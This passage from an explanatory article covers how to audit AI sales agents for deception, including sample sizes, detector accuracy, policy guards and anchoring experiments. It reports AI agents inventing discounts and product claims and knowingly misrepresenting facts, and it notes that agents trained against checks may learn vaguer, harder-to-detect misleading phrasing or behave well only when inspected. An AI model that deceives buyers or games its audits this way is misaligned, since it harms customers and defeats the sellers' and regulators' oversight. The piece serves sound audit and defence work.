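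They also assume that the checker never misses a violation. If it catches only a fraction *s* of them, the upper limit becomes 3/(*sn*). When Li and colleagues compared their AI judge with human labels on 50 emails, it caught 57% of the misaligned ones, which works out at four of seven. With a checker like that, 3,000 apparently clean conversations would allow about 1,750 violations in a million sales. (Seven emails are too few to measure the judge's accuracy well.)

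A sample with no violations can prove only a little, as the largest published audit of live AI sales agents shows. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested an agent called Javo on 100 websites, alongside an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Human auditors checked 2,000 randomly chosen conversations from each agent for unauthorised offers, such as an invented 15% discount. They found none from Javo and three from the GPT-5.2 agent.

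Javo's clean result is consistent with a rate of up to 0.15%. The trial paused an agent on a site if its weekly rate exceeded 0.1%, so the audit couldn't establish that Javo was below that threshold. Monitoring led to pauses on two sites over unauthorised discounts, but Tannenbaum doesn't say which agent was responsible. Tannenbaum founded the company that runs Javo, and the study had no independent statistical review.

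### Test buyers who push back

The calculation applies only to customers like the ones in the test. Suppose 10% of a shop's customers haggle, and its agent lies in 2% of those conversations but never in others. If none of the test buyers haggles, the shop will find no violations however many conversations it runs, but its agent will still lie to about 2,000 of the next million customers.

If 300 of the 3,000 test buyers haggle, the shop should find about six lies, and the chance of finding none is 0.2%. But if it finds none in those 300 conversations, the upper limit on the rate of lies to hagglers is 1%, ten times the limit for all customers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three works for subgroups like this. A seller that is especially worried about hagglers should therefore make them a larger share of its test buyers than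 it expects among its real customers.

Some violations, such as repeating an offer after a refusal, can happen only if the buyer resists. An agent also has little reason to invent a minimum price for a buyer who accepts its first offer. Test buyers should therefore say no, ask whether a "final" price is really final, exaggerate rival sellers' offers and mention personal troubles.

Most sellers will use other AI models as test buyers, and the choice of model can greatly affect the results. Tannenbaum reports that when two simulated customers scored the same models on a sales benchmark, the scores had a correlation of only 0.24, so an agent could do well with one and badly with the other. A seller can reduce this problem by using several simulated customers and starting them from real customers' opening messages.

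The test buyer also shouldn't decide whether the agent lied. Among the models that lied most in the customer service experiments, distrustful simulated customers caught about 72% of the lies told under a business incentive, and trusting ones caught only 32%. A seller that relies on complaints from real customers may also miss many of its agent's lies.

Finally, a good test includes sales in which the agent's claim is true, because otherwise a checker that objects to every deadline and refusal would get a perfect score. In 48 of the 112 cases in those experiments, the company was right to refuse the customer.

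### How well do automated detectors work?

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, and recall, the share of real violations that it finds.

Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, built an AI auditor to look for dark patterns on the websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. It worked through the steps for requesting a copy of someone's data, stopping before the final submission. On 100 sites that people had also examined, its precision was 88.0% and its recall 74.4%. It found 90.9% of unnecessary extra steps but only 40.5% of hidden information, presumably because something missing is harder to notice than something on the page. These figures exclude the sites where it couldn't finish. It reached the final submission on about 81%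 of all 456 sites.

Telling the model to act as an auditor reduced its precision from 61.0% to 49.9%, because it raised more false alarms. Adding worked examples of violations then increased precision to 79.9%. A shop that wants an AI model to review its sales chats should give it examples of violations, not just tell it to act as an auditor.

*Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) reports better results for another website detector, with 91% precision and 88% recall. The detector's false positives, about 7%, included assertive but legitimate pop-ups. Its false negatives, about 9%, were patterns that appeared several clicks into a site.

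*DECEPTICON* (2025) tested how well general-purpose models detect dark patterns. Each model noticed a dark pattern at least once in 63% or more of the tasks that contained one, but accuracy at individual steps ranged from 32% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's step accuracy was 39%, compared with 61% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a stronger, more expensive model doesn't necessarily detect dark patterns better.

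Those detectors worked on web pages, so their error rates may not carry over to sales conversations, which the vending emails resemble more closely. When Li and colleagues' system compared factual claims in those emails with the simulation's logs, it judged 40 of 46 correctly. Its main difficulty was noticing that an email contained a checkable claim. Of 472 disagreements between AI judges, 339 arose because one judge missed such a claim, and only two came from the program that compared claims with the logs.

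People disagree about dark patterns too. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down* (2026), three researchers labelled 24 pieces of AI output from creative writing tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.39 overall and 0.11 for excessive flattery. Agreement between Sun and colleagues' two annotators rose from 0.52 to 0.74 after they discussed their disagreements. A regulator that wants to police flattery or pressure should therefore publish worked examples before measuring violation rates.

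Regulators may not have to test every shop separately, because many shops rent their software. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) searched 11,000 shopping websites and found 22 outside companies whose services let shops display messages about other customers' activity. Testing one supplier's agent could reveal a fault that affects hundreds of shops, though each shop's prices and instructions would still need separate checks.

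### Building limits in or checking afterwards

A seller can prevent some violations instead of looking for them later. The most useful limit is to let the agent quote only prices from a verified record. The language model writes a sentence with a gap for the price, and an ordinary program fills it from the record. If the record has no genuine past price, the agent can't mention one.

Giving the agent access to the right data doesn't ensure that its claims are true. In the vending simulation, 44% of the claims that agents made immediately after a relevant check were false, compared with 29% of other claims. Checking clearly didn't prevent the errors, though it probably didn't cause them, since agents may have checked more often in complicated situations.

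*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes a stricter method. A program marks a number as verified only if it matches a data record for the right item, date and unit. But "was £1,000" could be false even if £1,000 matches the record of a list price. So the program also has to control the words around the number, for example by inserting "our price from 3 March to 31 May was £1,000" as a single block.

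Other systems limit what an agent can do. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a program that blocks a customer service agent's actions before they reach the company's systems if they break a written policy. Agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions in tests without the program and none with it. When the program explained why it had blocked an action, agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the program, a difference that could be chance. When it gave no reason, they completed 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. Such checks can also be too quick for a shopper to notice. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), they typically took 0.19 milliseconds on the server.

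In the mattress sale, a program like this could stop the agent from submitting an order for £760 with the delivery fee missing, but not from writing "most people pay the £800", because that is a sentence, not an action. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into similar controls, explicitly leaves out rules about what an agent may say.

Reviewing transcripts afterwards covers every kind of sentence, but by then the customer has read the message and may have paid. A shop can also check each message before sending it. Both agents in Tannenbaum's trial had a filter that compared prices, discounts and policy statements with the site's data before the customer saw them. The auditors still found three unauthorised offers from one agent.

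The best arrangement is probably fixed wording for prices, savings, deadlines and stock, a recorded yes from the customer before the agent adds an extra, and a review of randomly chosen conversations for everything else. Fixed wording also helps with the detectors' main weakness, because a program doesn't have to search for a price claim it inserted itself.

### Lawful sales and learned gaps

Fixed limits will block some honest sales talk. Suppose a shop lets its agent mention a "was" price only if at least a fifth of its sales were at that price. In the High Court's example, nobody bought a mattress at £1,000 because of a competitor the shop hadn't noticed. The agent couldn't mention the £1,000 price, although the judge thought the comparison was fair on the first day of the discount.

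This is a strong objection to a legal limit, because the seller could face a fine for a claim that misled nobody. It's a much weaker objection to a limit in the seller's own software, because the seller loses only a selling point. The shop can still charge £750, and it can ask a person to approve the claim.

Some evidence suggests that an agent can be taught to be careful without losing many sales. Tannenbaum trained one version of Javo without the examples that teach the agent to stick to permitted offers and catalogue facts. That version scored 7.13 out of 10 on a sales benchmark, against 7.01 for the careful version. On a test of retail customer service under company policies, the careful version completed 73% of tasks, against 58% for the other. The buyers in the sales benchmark were simulated, though, and a shop whose competitors exaggerate freely might lose more sales.

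A more serious objection is that an agent trained to pass a test may learn to mislead buyers in ways the test doesn't detect. In El and Zou's sales experiment, the original model's pitch for one product didn't say what its case was made of. One training method produced the phrase "high-quality materials", and another produced the invented claim that the case was silicone. A record check would catch the silicone claim but probably not the vaguer phrase. A developer that rewarded sales and penalised only claims that contradict the catalogue would probably get an agent that used many vague phrases.

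Counting lies can miss changes in how successful they are. In the customer service experiments, one kind of training made a model's lies more successful in some conversations without clearly making it lie more often under a business incentive. Li and colleagues also found 69 emails that passed both their text and record checks, although summaries of the agents' reasoning showed that the agents were knowingly misrepresenting something.

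Sellers can make a test harder to exploit by keeping some of the scripts secret, replacing them regularly and never using the results to train the agent. Regulators should also check random conversations with real customers. Choosing these conversations after they have happened prevents the agent from behaving well only during inspections.

### Measuring what a true anchor does

These checks don't catch an agent that exploits buyers with a true number. Some deception audits look for facts that a speaker has to conceal. In one *DECOR* (2026) task, a model must inflate the "original" price of some headphones to make a discount look bigger, and the decisive fact is their market price of about $80. But a shop that really charged £1,000 for a mattress can quote that price without concealing anything, and the quote will pass every record check.

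A randomised experiment can measure the effect of such a price. Suppose a shop sells a mattress for £750, with some room to haggle, and genuinely used to charge £1,000. Its agent mentions the £1,000 to only a random half of shoppers. The agent's instructions, the asking price and the minimum price are the same for everyone, so any systematic difference in spending comes from mentioning the £1,000.

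The shop should compare average spending per shopper, counting those who bought nothing as zero. Comparing only the buyers could mislead, because the anchor may change who buys as well as what they pay.

This takes a lot of shoppers. If one in ten buys, spending around £750, the average is £75 per shopper. To have an 80% chance of detecting a £5 difference in that average at the usual significance level, the shop would need about 32,000 shoppers in each group. A large retailer could reach that number quickly, but an inspector posing as a customer could not, so regulators would need the retailer's cooperation or its existing test results.

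Even if the anchor increases spending, that doesn't prove exploitation, because a genuine past price can be evidence of quality. The shop could add another randomly assigned group that sees the £1,000 price along with how many people paid it and the price the shop has charged most often. If the anchor raises spending only when the agent leaves out those facts, shoppers were probably inferring too much from it. If it raises spending just as much when the agent includes them, the past price may be useful information, or it may be influencing shoppers as the arbitrary number on the wheel of fortune did. Return rates would help show which explanation is more likely.

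The result is easier to interpret if the anchor gives buyers almost no information about the product being sold, as with a truthful mention of the shop's £4,000 handmade mattress. If that mention makes people pay more for the £750 mattress, it's hard to argue that they have learned something about its value. A court would still have to decide how much more they must pay before the effect counts as a material distortion, and the EU's Court of Justice has given no figure.

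The same question is much cheaper to study when the buyer is software. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tested eight language models on pairs of products with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added a selling cue to one product in each pair. It then varied the prices to find what gap would offset the cue for each model. If a buyer's agent kept choosing a mattress labelled "was £1,000" until it cost £40 more than an identical one without the label, the label would be worth £40 to the seller.
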